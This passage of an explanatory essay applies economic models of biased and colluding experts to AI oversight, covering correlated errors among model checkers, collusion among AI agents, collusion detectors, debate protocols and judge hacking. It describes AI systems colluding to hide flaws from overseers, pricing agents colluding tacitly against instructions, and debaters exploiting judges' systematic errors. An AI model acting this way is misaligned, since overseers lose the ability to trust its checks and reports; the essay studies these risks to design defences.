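This makes it risky to let such experts hear one another. In the example with the 60 percent belief, suppose nine inspectors speak in turn. If the first says that the embankment is sound, the chance that it is rises to 74 percent. That outweighs any single test, so the other eight will agree with him whatever they found. The minister would be wrong 35 percent of the time with one inspector, 28 percent with nine who speak in turn, and 17 percent with nine who send sealed letters. Catonini and colleagues note that for identical experts of this kind, public advice in turn is never better than independent advice.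 Austen-Smith's ranking was the reverse, so the minister needs to know whether her advisers care about the budget or about their careers.

Private discussion among the inspectors can help when the initial belief is strong. If the embankment is initially thought 70 percent likely to be sound, two inspectors whose tests both indicate weakness will put the chance of weakness at 60 percent after conferring and report it, though neither would have done so alone. Discussion does harm when the initial belief is 60 percent. If the inspectors' results conflict, they return to the initial belief and say that the embankment is sound, which hides the conflict. Catonini and colleagues find that the case for letting experts confer grows with the number of experts. The quack in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* also sometimes tells the judge what she already believes, but he does so because he has nothing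 better to offer.

### AI systems that check each other

Developers often use one language model to check another's work. Even if neither model is biased and they do not coordinate, the check helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

Suppose two checkers answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of cases. If one errs in 60 percent of the cases where the other does, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percent. The second checker then catches 40 percent of the first one's errors instead of 80 percent. When the two agree, they are wrong about one time in seven, compared with one in seventeen if their errors were independent.

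Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the example this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so a joint error rate of 12 percent means a correlation of 0.5.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, with 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture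 agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even after allowing for those two factors. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. To correct for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as (A − E)/(1 − E), where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even between models from different developers.

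They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. This is partly because good models resemble good judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen judge passed 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

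*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) finds the same problem in newer models. It converts the average correlation r among n experts into an effective number of independent experts, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which is the reciprocal of the variance formula. The average correlation among nine models from seven families was 0.39, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise this number above 2.6.

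Even the average correlation can make a group of models look safer than it is. Three models may each be wrong on half the questions, with no correlation between any two, but all three may be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore measured joint failure directly in 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On a set of competition mathematics problems, every model failed on the same 5.2 percent, while a standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but no method of choosing among these models' answers could have got any of them right.

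On other questions, at least one expert knows the answer, but it is hard to tell which one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and at least one was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The majority was right on 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.

In a test by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different developers only slightly changed how often both accepted a false claim. The test used 15 open-weight models from five families. Simple classifiers, called probes, read each model's verdict on whether a claim was true from its internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With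 another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

Their formula shows why the gain is so small. If two checkers are each wrong 20 percent of the time, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both are wrong from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each error rate to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent. A less accurate checker from another family can easily be worse than a more accurate one from the same family.

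Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Models that rarely contradict themselves make mostly errors of this kind.

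## What happens when the experts collude?

Two AI models can make the same mistake without any coordination. Experts who coordinate are more dangerous because they can choose the mistake that suits them. Equilibrium doesn't protect the minister against this, because it guarantees only that no expert gains by changing his strategy alone. Two experts who change their strategies together may both gain.

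### When a joint lie helps both experts

Suppose two advisers each want the minister to spend €10 million more than is needed (b = 1/10), and the need is €50 million. Each sends her a figure in a sealed letter and she spends the lower of the two, so neither can raise the budget if the other tells the truth. But if they agree beforehand to both write €60 million, she spends the amount they want. They don't need to trust each other, because breaking the agreement could only lower the budget.

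Subtracting €10 million doesn't help, because advisers who want the same budget and agree on what to write are in effect a single adviser. If she expects them to collude, the most she can learn is whether the need is above or below €30 million, and her expected loss is 0.0308 instead of zero.

Collusion does less harm when one of the experts is only moderately biased. Suppose an adviser wants €2.5 million too much and a contractor wants €11.1 million too much. Both would prefer any budget between €50 million and €55 million to the right one, which is €50 million. But if they agreed on €54 million, the adviser would secretly write €52.5 million and get the budget he wants. Unless they can enforce an agreement, they can't raise the budget by more than the adviser's bias of €2.5 million.

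If an official wants to spend too little and an engineer too much, no joint lie helps both. Any budget above the right one, €50 million, is worse for the official, and any budget below it is worse for the engineer. This is true however large their biases are.

The official and the engineer may still make a deal if they can pay each other. Suppose their biases are −0.05 and 0.15, so that the official wants €45 million and the engineer €65 million, and they value their losses in money. Their combined loss from a budget a is

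(a − θ + 0.05)² + (a − θ − 0.15)²,

which is smallest when a = θ + 0.05. They therefore aim at the truth plus their average bias, or €55 million. Moving the budget from 50 to 55 saves the engineer 0.0125 and costs the official 0.0075, so any payment between these amounts leaves both better off.

If the two experts' biases are equal and opposite, they average to zero, and the pair jointly wants what the minister wants. Side payments between them could then help her. An official and an engineer who are both extremists will not reveal the whole truth if they act separately. But if they could make binding deals, and she knew it, the budget that suited them best as a pair would also be the best one for her. A minister who suspects side payments should therefore look for experts whose biases cancel out, not just experts who disagree.

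### Trading favours across two issues

With two issues, experts can collude without paying each other. Suppose the right budgets are 3 for river walls and 5 for drainage, in units of €10 million. An engineer wants 1 too much for walls, so his bias is (1, 0), and a builder wants 1 too much for drainage, so his is (0, 1). Battaglini's method asks each expert about the budget on which he has no bias, so the engineer reports on drainage and the builder on walls.

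If both are honest, each has a squared loss of 1. If each overstates his figure by 0.5, the minister chooses (3.5, 5.5), and each man's loss falls to 0.5 because the other's lie benefits him. In general, if each overstates by t, each has a loss of (t − 1)² + t², which is below 1 for any t between 0 and 1.

The table gives the engineer's loss and then the builder's.

| | Builder is honest about walls | Builder overstates walls |
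|---|---|---|
| Engineer is honest about drainage | 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 1.25 |
| Engineer overstates drainage | 1.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The engineer and the builder each lose less by being honest, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so their deal should collapse if they advise the minister only once, in secret. If they advise her every year and can see what she was told, each can punish a broken promise the next time.

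Unless two experts' biases are exactly opposite, there is some direction in which both want to move the decision. Battaglini's method works only if the biases don't lie along the same line, so any two experts it can handle could both benefit by coordinating a lie.

In *Eliciting information from a committee*, Zapechelnyuk (2013) considers a decision-maker setting the rules for a committee of informed experts who collude in what they disclose. Under fairly general conditions, the decision-maker can obtain full disclosure if and only if the resulting decision is Pareto undominated for the members, meaning that no other decision would make one of them better off without making another worse off.

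The condition suggests preventing collusion by choosing the committee so that every move away from the right decision makes at least one member worse off. The minister could add an official who wants 1 too little for both walls and drainage, with a bias of (−1, −1). The three biases then add up to zero, so any change that brings the decision closer to what some members want moves it further from what another wants. This blocks a deal among all three, though two of them might still conspire against the third.

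### Lobbyists who act as one

Some experts support their advice by spending money, for example on a strike or a lobbying campaign. *Trust, Coordination, and the Industrial Organization of Political Activism* (Battaglini and Bénabou, 2003) studies interest groups that all want the same policy. Each group has its own imperfect information and has to pay to lobby, and the policymaker sees only how many groups lobby.

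Suppose three groups want an embankment replaced. The minister thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it needs replacing and will replace it if her estimate reaches 50 percent. Each group has a test that is right 80 percent of the time, and lobbying costs each group about a fifth of what it would gain from a replacement. A group always lobbies if its test indicates weakness, but it may also lobby if the test indicates that the embankment is sound.

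If the groups act independently, there are two equilibria of interest. In the one Battaglini and Bénabou call high-trust, the minister sometimes acts when only two groups lobby. The third group's silence is evidence against acting, so the other two can convince her only if groups rarely lobby without good reason. A group with an unfavourable test lobbies 8 percent of the time. In the low-trust equilibrium, she acts only if all three lobby. Each group can rely on the others to support its case, and one with an unfavourable test lobbies 62 percent of the time.

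If the groups share their results and coordinate, they behave like a single lobbyist, so either all three lobby or none does. In the example, they lobby whenever at least two tests are favourable, and 82 percent of the time when only one is.

| How the groups lobby | Average number that lobby | How often the minister is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with high trust | 1.3 | 15% |
| Independently, with low trust | 2.3 | 30% |
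| Together | 1.8 | 30% |

Without lobbying, she would leave the embankment alone and be wrong 30 percent of the time. Coordinated groups don't improve on this, because when all three lobby there is still only an even chance that the embankment needs replacing. The money they spend is wasted, though even more is wasted when trust is low. Battaglini and Bénabou prove that coordinated lobbying always leaves society worse off than no lobbying.

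High trust tends to arise when the policymaker is hard to persuade, and low trust when she is nearly persuaded already. Battaglini and Bénabou find that, for three groups with accurate enough information, if she is hard to persuade, everyone, including the lobbyists, prefers the groups to stay independent because independence makes them more credible. If she is easy to persuade and independence would lead to low trust, everyone prefers the groups to coordinate. A government can use its laws and institutions to encourage independence or coordination. As a possible example, Battaglini and Bénabou mention left-wing governments in Italy that tried to set up direct negotiations with the major unions in the early 1990s.

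### Interest groups with different wishes

*The Informational Effects of Competition and Collusion in Legislative Politics* (Martimort and Semenov, 2008) reaches a similar conclusion about two groups that want different things. Only the group itself knows which policy it prefers. The legislature can commit to a rule for responding to the groups' requests but can't pay them, while the groups can pay each other.

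Suppose two river authorities each have a preferred budget, which is equally likely to be anything from nothing to €100 million. The minister wants to spend the average of the two plus something extra, because the general public also benefits.

| Extra amount the minister wants | Her expected loss if the authorities compete | Her expected loss if they form a coalition |
|---|---|---|
| €5 million | 0.0104 | 0.0024 |
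| €15 million | 0.0111 | 0.0179 |

Authorities that form a coalition ask for the average of their two preferred budgets. If she wants only €5 million more than that average, she does well to grant any joint request of at least €15 million. If she wants €15 million more, the coalition asks for too little, and she has to insist on at least €45 million, so her decision uses less of what the authorities know.

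When the authorities compete, she needs a rule that makes honesty each one's best choice, whatever the other reports. Under such a rule, the budget can depend on only one request at a time. With an extra €15 million in mind, she should spend the larger request, because this brings the budget closer to what she wants. She should set a minimum of €30 million and a maximum of €80 million, but if both ask for more than €80 million, she should spend the smaller request.

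The case for a coalition assumes that its members know each other's wishes. Martimort and Semenov think this is realistic for long-standing trade associations. They find that a coalition is never the best arrangement, for the legislature or for the groups, if its members need incentives to tell each other the truth.

If coordination harms the decision-maker, she might try to stop her experts from talking to each other. Ali and Bohren (2019), in *Should straw polls be banned?*, study this for a committee of partly informed experts who agree with each other but not with her. She acts if enough of them vote in favour. If the committee plays the equilibrium it likes best, she gains nothing by forbidding discussion before the vote. A ban helps in some of their examples, but only when she can choose which equilibrium the committee plays or uses a more unusual voting rule, such as one that treats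 members differently.

### Experts who use each other to be believed

Experts with the same interests can also benefit from being checked. The engineer in the earlier example gets an embankment replaced 60 percent of the time by committing to publish the result of a slanted test. If nobody else saw the result and he could announce what he liked, he would always announce a failure, and the minister would ignore him.

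Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou show in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021) that a second expert with the same interests can replace commitment. Both engineers order the same slanted test, and each privately reports the result. If their reports differ, the minister leaves the embankment alone, so neither gains by falsely reporting a failure on his own. She can therefore believe them when they agree. The engineers do as well as they could have with commitment, but she is still wrong 30 percent of the time.

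This works only if the experts can order exactly the same test and the minister can respond to conflicting reports in a way that punishes a liar whatever the true result was. Atakan and colleagues prove that such a response always exists for the test the experts like best, and also when the second expert's preferences are a mixture of the first expert's and the minister's.

The minister can benefit from the same check. In another equilibrium, both engineers order an accurate test because she ignores them if they order anything else. More generally, Atakan and colleagues find that in almost every case where experts gain from persuasion, some equilibrium also leaves the decision-maker better off than she would be without advice.

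All of these equilibria fail if the engineers can agree on what to report. When the embankment passes the test, they would both gain if they both reported that it had failed. If the minister expected that, she would ignore their reports and never replace the embankment. The engineers, like the lobbyists, are more persuasive when they can't coordinate.

### Could AI systems be kept from colluding?

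Developers can ask one AI system to propose a plan and others to look for flaws in it. This would be especially useful for systems too capable for people to check unaided, but many researchers worry that such systems would collude to hide the flaws. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues that designers can readily prevent collusion, even among systems far more capable than people. He returns to the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025).

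Drexler argues that collusion is easiest when the colluders are few and similar, communicate freely, meet repeatedly, can observe what the others did, and all know that these conditions hold. Collusion is also easier if it can survive a few defectors. It is harder among many different systems with opposed objectives and little contact, particularly if one honest report is enough to expose a lie.

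He adds that designers have ordinary reasons to create the conditions that make collusion harder. Several different systems will propose better answers than one, and critics rewarded for finding flaws will improve those answers. Limiting communication between components avoids unwanted dependencies. Designers can also use fixed models that treat each problem as new, so that no system can reward or punish another for what it did last time.

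The theory of collusion among experts partly supports him. The engineer and the builder needed repeated dealings to keep their bargain to trade favours. But the two advisers who both wrote 60 could collude without repeated dealings, so some collusion would still occur even if the systems met only once.

Using more systems as checkers helps only if they decide independently. Suppose each checker would report a deliberate flaw 20 percent of the time. With ten independent checkers, the flaw goes unreported 11 percent of the time, and with 20 this falls to about 1 percent. If the ten are copies of one model and always decide alike, the flaw goes unreported 80 percent of the time.

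Critics think that very capable systems would find a way around these arrangements. If they would all do better by cooperating, they might each work out what the others would do and coordinate without exchanging messages. This is easiest to imagine for copies of one model. But models from different developers also learn from much of the same text, and it is hard to restrict communication between systems that people use over the internet.

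Opposed objectives may also protect less than they seem to. If a critic's score rises when a proposer's score falls, the critic has nothing to gain from a joint lie about the score. But if both also want fewer restrictions on AI systems, they agree on a second issue, and a deal across two issues is ruled out only when the two sides' interests are exactly opposite. However, systems with different goals are rivals as well as potential allies, and one that partly shares people's aims might side with people.

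Drexler replies that his argument doesn't assume any limit on intelligence. He disputes the claim that collusion is inevitable, so he only has to show that some arrangements would prevent it. But a developer needs good evidence that her particular arrangement would.

### Do AI systems collude without being told to?

Some AI agents already collude, at least when they set prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports experiments in which agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, set prices for competing firms. A firm could win customers by undercutting its rivals, but the rivals could respond in the next round. The agents tended towards tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without any agreement, even when their prompts told them not to collude. Earlier experiments found the same tendency in GPT-4 agents told only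 to maximise profit.

These markets have most of the conditions that Drexler says favour collusion, since a few similar agents meet repeatedly and see each other's prices. High prices also serve the goal the agents were given. So the experiments show that AI systems can coordinate without an agreement, but they don't test whether a diverse set of checkers would hide a flaw from the people relying on them.

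In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) list reports of unprompted collusion in settings closer to oversight, including agents that review each other's work and agents trained against an overseer. In most of their own experiments, though, several AI agents discuss a decision, such as a hiring choice, and some have private instructions to steer the group towards the option that the evidence doesn't support. In a further test, agents with identical prompts could choose whether to join the scheme. Some joined and others refused, so the prompt alone did not determine what they did.

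These experiments were mainly meant to test detectors that look for signs of collusion in a model's internal activations. Earlier tests had compared colluders, who had all been told to collude, with honest agents who had not. Mohsin and Rahman added agents who received the instructions and refused. Their version of one published detector flagged 88 percent of the colluders but also 85 percent of the refusers, so it was mostly detecting the instructions rather than the decision to follow them.

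A detector trained on the agents' own choices did better, but it caught only 45 percent of attempts when set to raise a false alarm in 1 percent of innocent cases. More encouragingly, detectors did identify agents that had learned a collusive goal in training without being told to collude. Monitors that read only the conversation are more fundamentally limited, because colluders may never reveal their aim in it.

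### Separation, diversity and rewards for reporting

Since detection is unreliable, developers may do better to make collusion unattractive. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, draw ideas from the methods governments use against cartels. One is to separate the participants. Auctioneers who fear collusion often prefer sealed bids to open ones, because a bidder can then break a cartel agreement without the others noticing in time to respond. Similarly, a developer can stop AI checkers from seeing each other's verdicts.

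Similar systems can reach the same decision independently even when they are kept separate, which is why Drexler also wants them to be diverse. Buying models from different companies may not provide that diversity, since their errors often coincide.

Rewards for reporting collusion can make it harder for colluders to trust each other. When the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided its entire fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. The minister could offer her two advisers a similar incentive. Each gains 0.01 when they both write 60 instead of 50, so a larger reward for proving that they had agreed to lie would tempt either to confess. Each would also worry that the other might confess first. But she should pay only for proof, or an adviser could earn the reward by inventing a conspiracy.

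Idowu and colleagues suggest that an AI platform could waive punishment for the first agent that hands over records of collusion, and could run agents whose only job is to report it. It is unclear how well these proposals would work on language models. Copies of one model might all confess or all stay silent, in which case there would be no race to confess first.

More evidence supports penalties, though it comes from much simpler systems. In a simulation that Idowu and colleagues describe, pricing programs learned to collude, and a large enough penalty for charging more than the market average almost eliminated the collusion. Penalties are harder to apply to more complex systems, because it may be unclear which agent caused the collusion, and a developer can replace a banned model with a slightly altered copy. Harsh penalties may also discourage useful cooperation between agents.

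*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* instead recommends testing how agents behave before they are allowed to make market decisions. Firms would have to show that their agents compete in situations like those they will face, whatever their prompts or written reasoning suggest. Such a test doesn't require working out what an agent intends, which is an advantage when detectors are unreliable. It would still miss agents that compete in the tested situations but collude in others.

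## What can debate between AI systems achieve in theory?

Developers who want AI systems to expose each other's mistakes have to give them a reason to do so. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a contest in which two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The developers reward only winning, so one system's gain is always the other's loss. They train the systems through many such debates, which can be between two copies of one model. After training, users can ask for an answer without a debate.

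Debate is meant to let a judge supervise systems far more capable than she is, because following an argument is easier than answering the question herself. In the original version, both systems may give the same answer, so neither has to lie, but many later versions assign them opposing answers.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with a picture that the debaters can see and the judge can't. Suppose it shows a cat, and one debater says so while the other says it is a dog. They can describe the picture however they like, but each may reveal only one pixel. The honest debater marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. The other replies that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. The honest debater answers that a blade would also show green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle around that spot. They now disagree about the colour of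 particular pixels, so the honest debater reveals one and wins.

The debaters can settle most points without using up their pixels. If one of them lies about a pixel, the other can reveal that pixel and win, so a debater who doesn't challenge a claim is in effect accepting it. The debate also follows a single line of argument, because a debater who abandons a claim loses. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur can't evaluate a professional's moves but can watch two professionals play and see who wins.

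### If the judge can check nothing

A debater rewarded only for winning tries to persuade the judge whatever the truth is. It therefore resembles an extremist in Krishna and Morgan's model, where two opposed extremists reveal nothing. Debate also reveals nothing if the judge has no way to check what the debaters say.

Suppose one debater must argue that an embankment needs replacing and the other that it is sound. Both know the truth. The judge's verdict can depend only on what they say, so let v(m) be the probability that she rules for replacement after hearing the debate m. One debater chooses its statements to maximize v(m), and the other to minimize it. Each debater can make the same statements whether or not the embankment is sound, so they play the same zero-sum game in both cases.

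Any such game with a finite number of possible statements has a value V. The debater for replacement can make sure of winning with probability at least V, and its opponent can make sure that it wins with probability at most V. In equilibrium it therefore wins with probability V whether the embankment is weak or sound. If the embankment is weak with probability p, the judge is right with probability

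pV + (1 − p)(1 − V).

This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. She would do at least as well by ignoring the debate and choosing the more likely answer. Longer debates, smarter debaters and different ways of judging may change V, but they can't make it depend on the truth.

If the debaters can choose their own answers, honesty can be an equilibrium, for example when both tell the truth and the judge picks the winner at random. But they would be just as willing to agree on a falsehood, so rewarding wins gives them no reason to be honest. Irving and colleagues similarly note that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the result.

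All the information in a debate must therefore come from what the judge can verify, or from lies being harder to defend than the truth. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though they say whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. In their first experiment, two programs argued over which digit an image showed, each revealing three real pixels to an image classifier that acted as the judge. The honest program won on 88.9 percent of the images, whereas the classifier recognised only 59.4 percent from six random pixels.

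Checkable claims help the judge as hard evidence helped the minister, who could rely on two extremists if both had the survey. Debate is meant for cases where there is too much evidence for the judge to read, and the debaters' disagreement shows her which part matters. Opposed experts can also be informative if they commit in advance to how they will report. Collina and colleagues cite work by Ravindran and Cui showing that experts with exactly opposed interests who make this commitment reveal the state in every equilibrium, but only under a condition that usually requires each state to have a different best action.

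### Debaters with unlimited computing power

To find out how much debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one system can give this judge a solution to check, the judge can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be hard to find. If two systems debate for a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. One example is finding perfect play in any game with a polynomial limit on its length.

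A counting problem shows how this works. Suppose an embankment has 1,024 sections, of which 300 are weak, and the judge has time to inspect only one. One debater, the proposer, claims that 310 are weak. It must also say how many are in each half, and the two figures must add up to 310, so at least one is false. The other debater, the critic, picks out a false figure, and the proposer has to divide that half in the same way. After ten divisions, the proposer is making a false claim about a single section, which the judge inspects. If the proposer had given the true numbers, the critic would have had no false figure to pick out. A million sections would take only 20 divisions.

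The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Under these conditions, for every PSPACE problem there is a judge who would reach the right answer. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since they don't expect real systems to solve all such problems.

### Honest debaters with limited computing power

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a liar might have more than an honest opponent. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The proposer writes out its whole argument, the critic points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A false conclusion requires at least one false step, and an honest critic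 can find it by going through the argument. If a system drafts a long contract, for example, people would have to judge only a small, fixed number of sentences.

Human judgements also vary from person to person. Suppose a proposer reviewing research on caffeine and learning leaves out a study because it considers the methods flawed. It estimates a 75 percent chance that a person would agree. If the critic objects, the judge asks human raters, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 percent.

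Errors too small to detect at any one step could still add up over a long argument. The theorem for this case therefore assumes that if the probability of every judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the conclusion shifts by at most Kδ. The honest debater then wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise this as high as necessary. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. Even if K is 1, the protocol as written still requires about 20 million judgements on the disputed step, although a version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer uses different constants.

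A more basic restriction is that the proposer must write out an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. A very capable system may reach correct conclusions that it can't support with such an argument.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The proposer in the counting example didn't have to write out everything, because it only had to defend the part that the critic attacked. But when computing power is limited, this way of debating lets a liar avoid being caught. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it had appeared in debates between people.

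Suppose the proposer says that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. The proposer divides the range where the smaller factor would have to lie into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, so the critic knows that one of the ten claims is false. But the critic can't find out which one without factoring the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. It has to guess, and will probably attack a true claim and lose.

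*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. The proposer, here called the prover, still breaks its claim into parts. The critic, called the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks one part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. It breaks that part down further, the estimator gives new probabilities, and they continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge. At each stage, the prover gains if the new probabilities, or finally the person's judgement, differ from the old estimate in the direction it predicted, and loses if they differ in the other direction.

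In the factoring example, the estimator can report that exactly one of the ten claims is false and give each a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover can't identify the false claim either, so it will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way again, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little, and the estimator has already rejected the claim that the number is prime.

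Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against any dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has. An honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if it knows the answer to every part of its argument and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number.

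For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, ρ is 4 for the claim that most studies find this, because overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all the studies). An argument with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10, because a 1 percent risk of error at each step can add up to a 10 percent risk for the conclusion. An argument that is too unstable loses even if it is correct, since the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. This makes the protocol less useful, but it doesn't lead it to accept false claims.

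When both conditions nearly always hold, the prover almost always answers correctly if the estimator plays its best reply to the prover's chosen strategy. But the reward for honesty may be small, because the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, while the last stage alone can be worth up to 1. Training might not pick up such a weak signal. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the current version corrects by defining stability differently.

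### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the number of bits the judge must read. The paper again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. One debater writes out every operation in a computation, and the other points to a false one. If there are s simple logical operations, the judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which one is disputed and three more to check it. For a computation with a trillion operations, she reads at most 43 bits.

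The judge can't do much better than this. If she reads k bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, there are fewer than 2^k positions she might read. If the answer may depend on any of the n bits in the question, she therefore needs to read at least about log₂ n bits, or 20 for a question of a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that efficient debate can settle exactly those problems for which the judge's reading grows only in proportion to log n. They leave open whether this remains true when the debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models need so little reading.

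### Judges who make predictable mistakes

These results assume that the judge's final check is right, or at worst that her errors are random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper leaves open what happens if she consistently gets certain questions wrong. Consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones because a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards them.

Suppose the judge would accept a lie at 1 percent of the steps in an argument, and the liar knows which steps. If the liar can put the lie at any of 100 steps, there is a 63 percent chance that the judge would accept it at one or more of them. In that case, the judge will side with the liar even though an honest critic points to the false step.

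Voudouris, Witte and Akata analyse this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that they show systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and argue that a jury of diverse judges may reduce the risk. Majority voting doesn't help if the jurors share a bias. The jury also has to be right about the claims a debater can steer it towards, not just about most claims.

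The table extends the example to a jury of three that decides by majority. It shows the probability that a liar can find a step where the lie will succeed.

| Steps where the lie could go | One judge | Three judges with independent errors | Three judges with the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.03% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% | 63% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 26% | nearly 100% |

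A diverse jury helps a great deal, but a long enough argument gives a dishonest debater a good chance of winning even against three independent judges. Real judges have predictable weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 62 percent of 196 responses sided with a debater who exploited a bias. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concludes that with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what they can do.

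### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is the argument and evidence that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre, and use the paper only if it passes several further debates.

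The developer would have to defend four claims: that training has taught the agent to debate nearly as well as possible, that an agent that debates this well is almost always right, that the agent will stay this accurate while in use, and that its remaining mistakes can't cause a disaster.

The claim that good debaters are almost always right holds only if the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments, which in the prover-estimator version requires stable arguments. The judges' errors must also not be too systematic. Even then, debate is only a shortcut to the verdict people would reach if they considered every argument and counterargument, and that verdict could be wrong. A debater might use a word in different senses in different parts of its argument, and a judge who sees only one part wouldn't notice. Buhl and colleagues point out that questioning separate copies of a debater can prevent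 this, but that the prover-estimator protocol doesn't include it.

To keep the agent honest while it is in use, the developer would keep running debates about its actions and retrain it on the results. This works only where a few mistakes do little harm. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and 0.1 percent of them are wrong, the developer should assume the agent will choose the ten wrong actions that do the most damage together.

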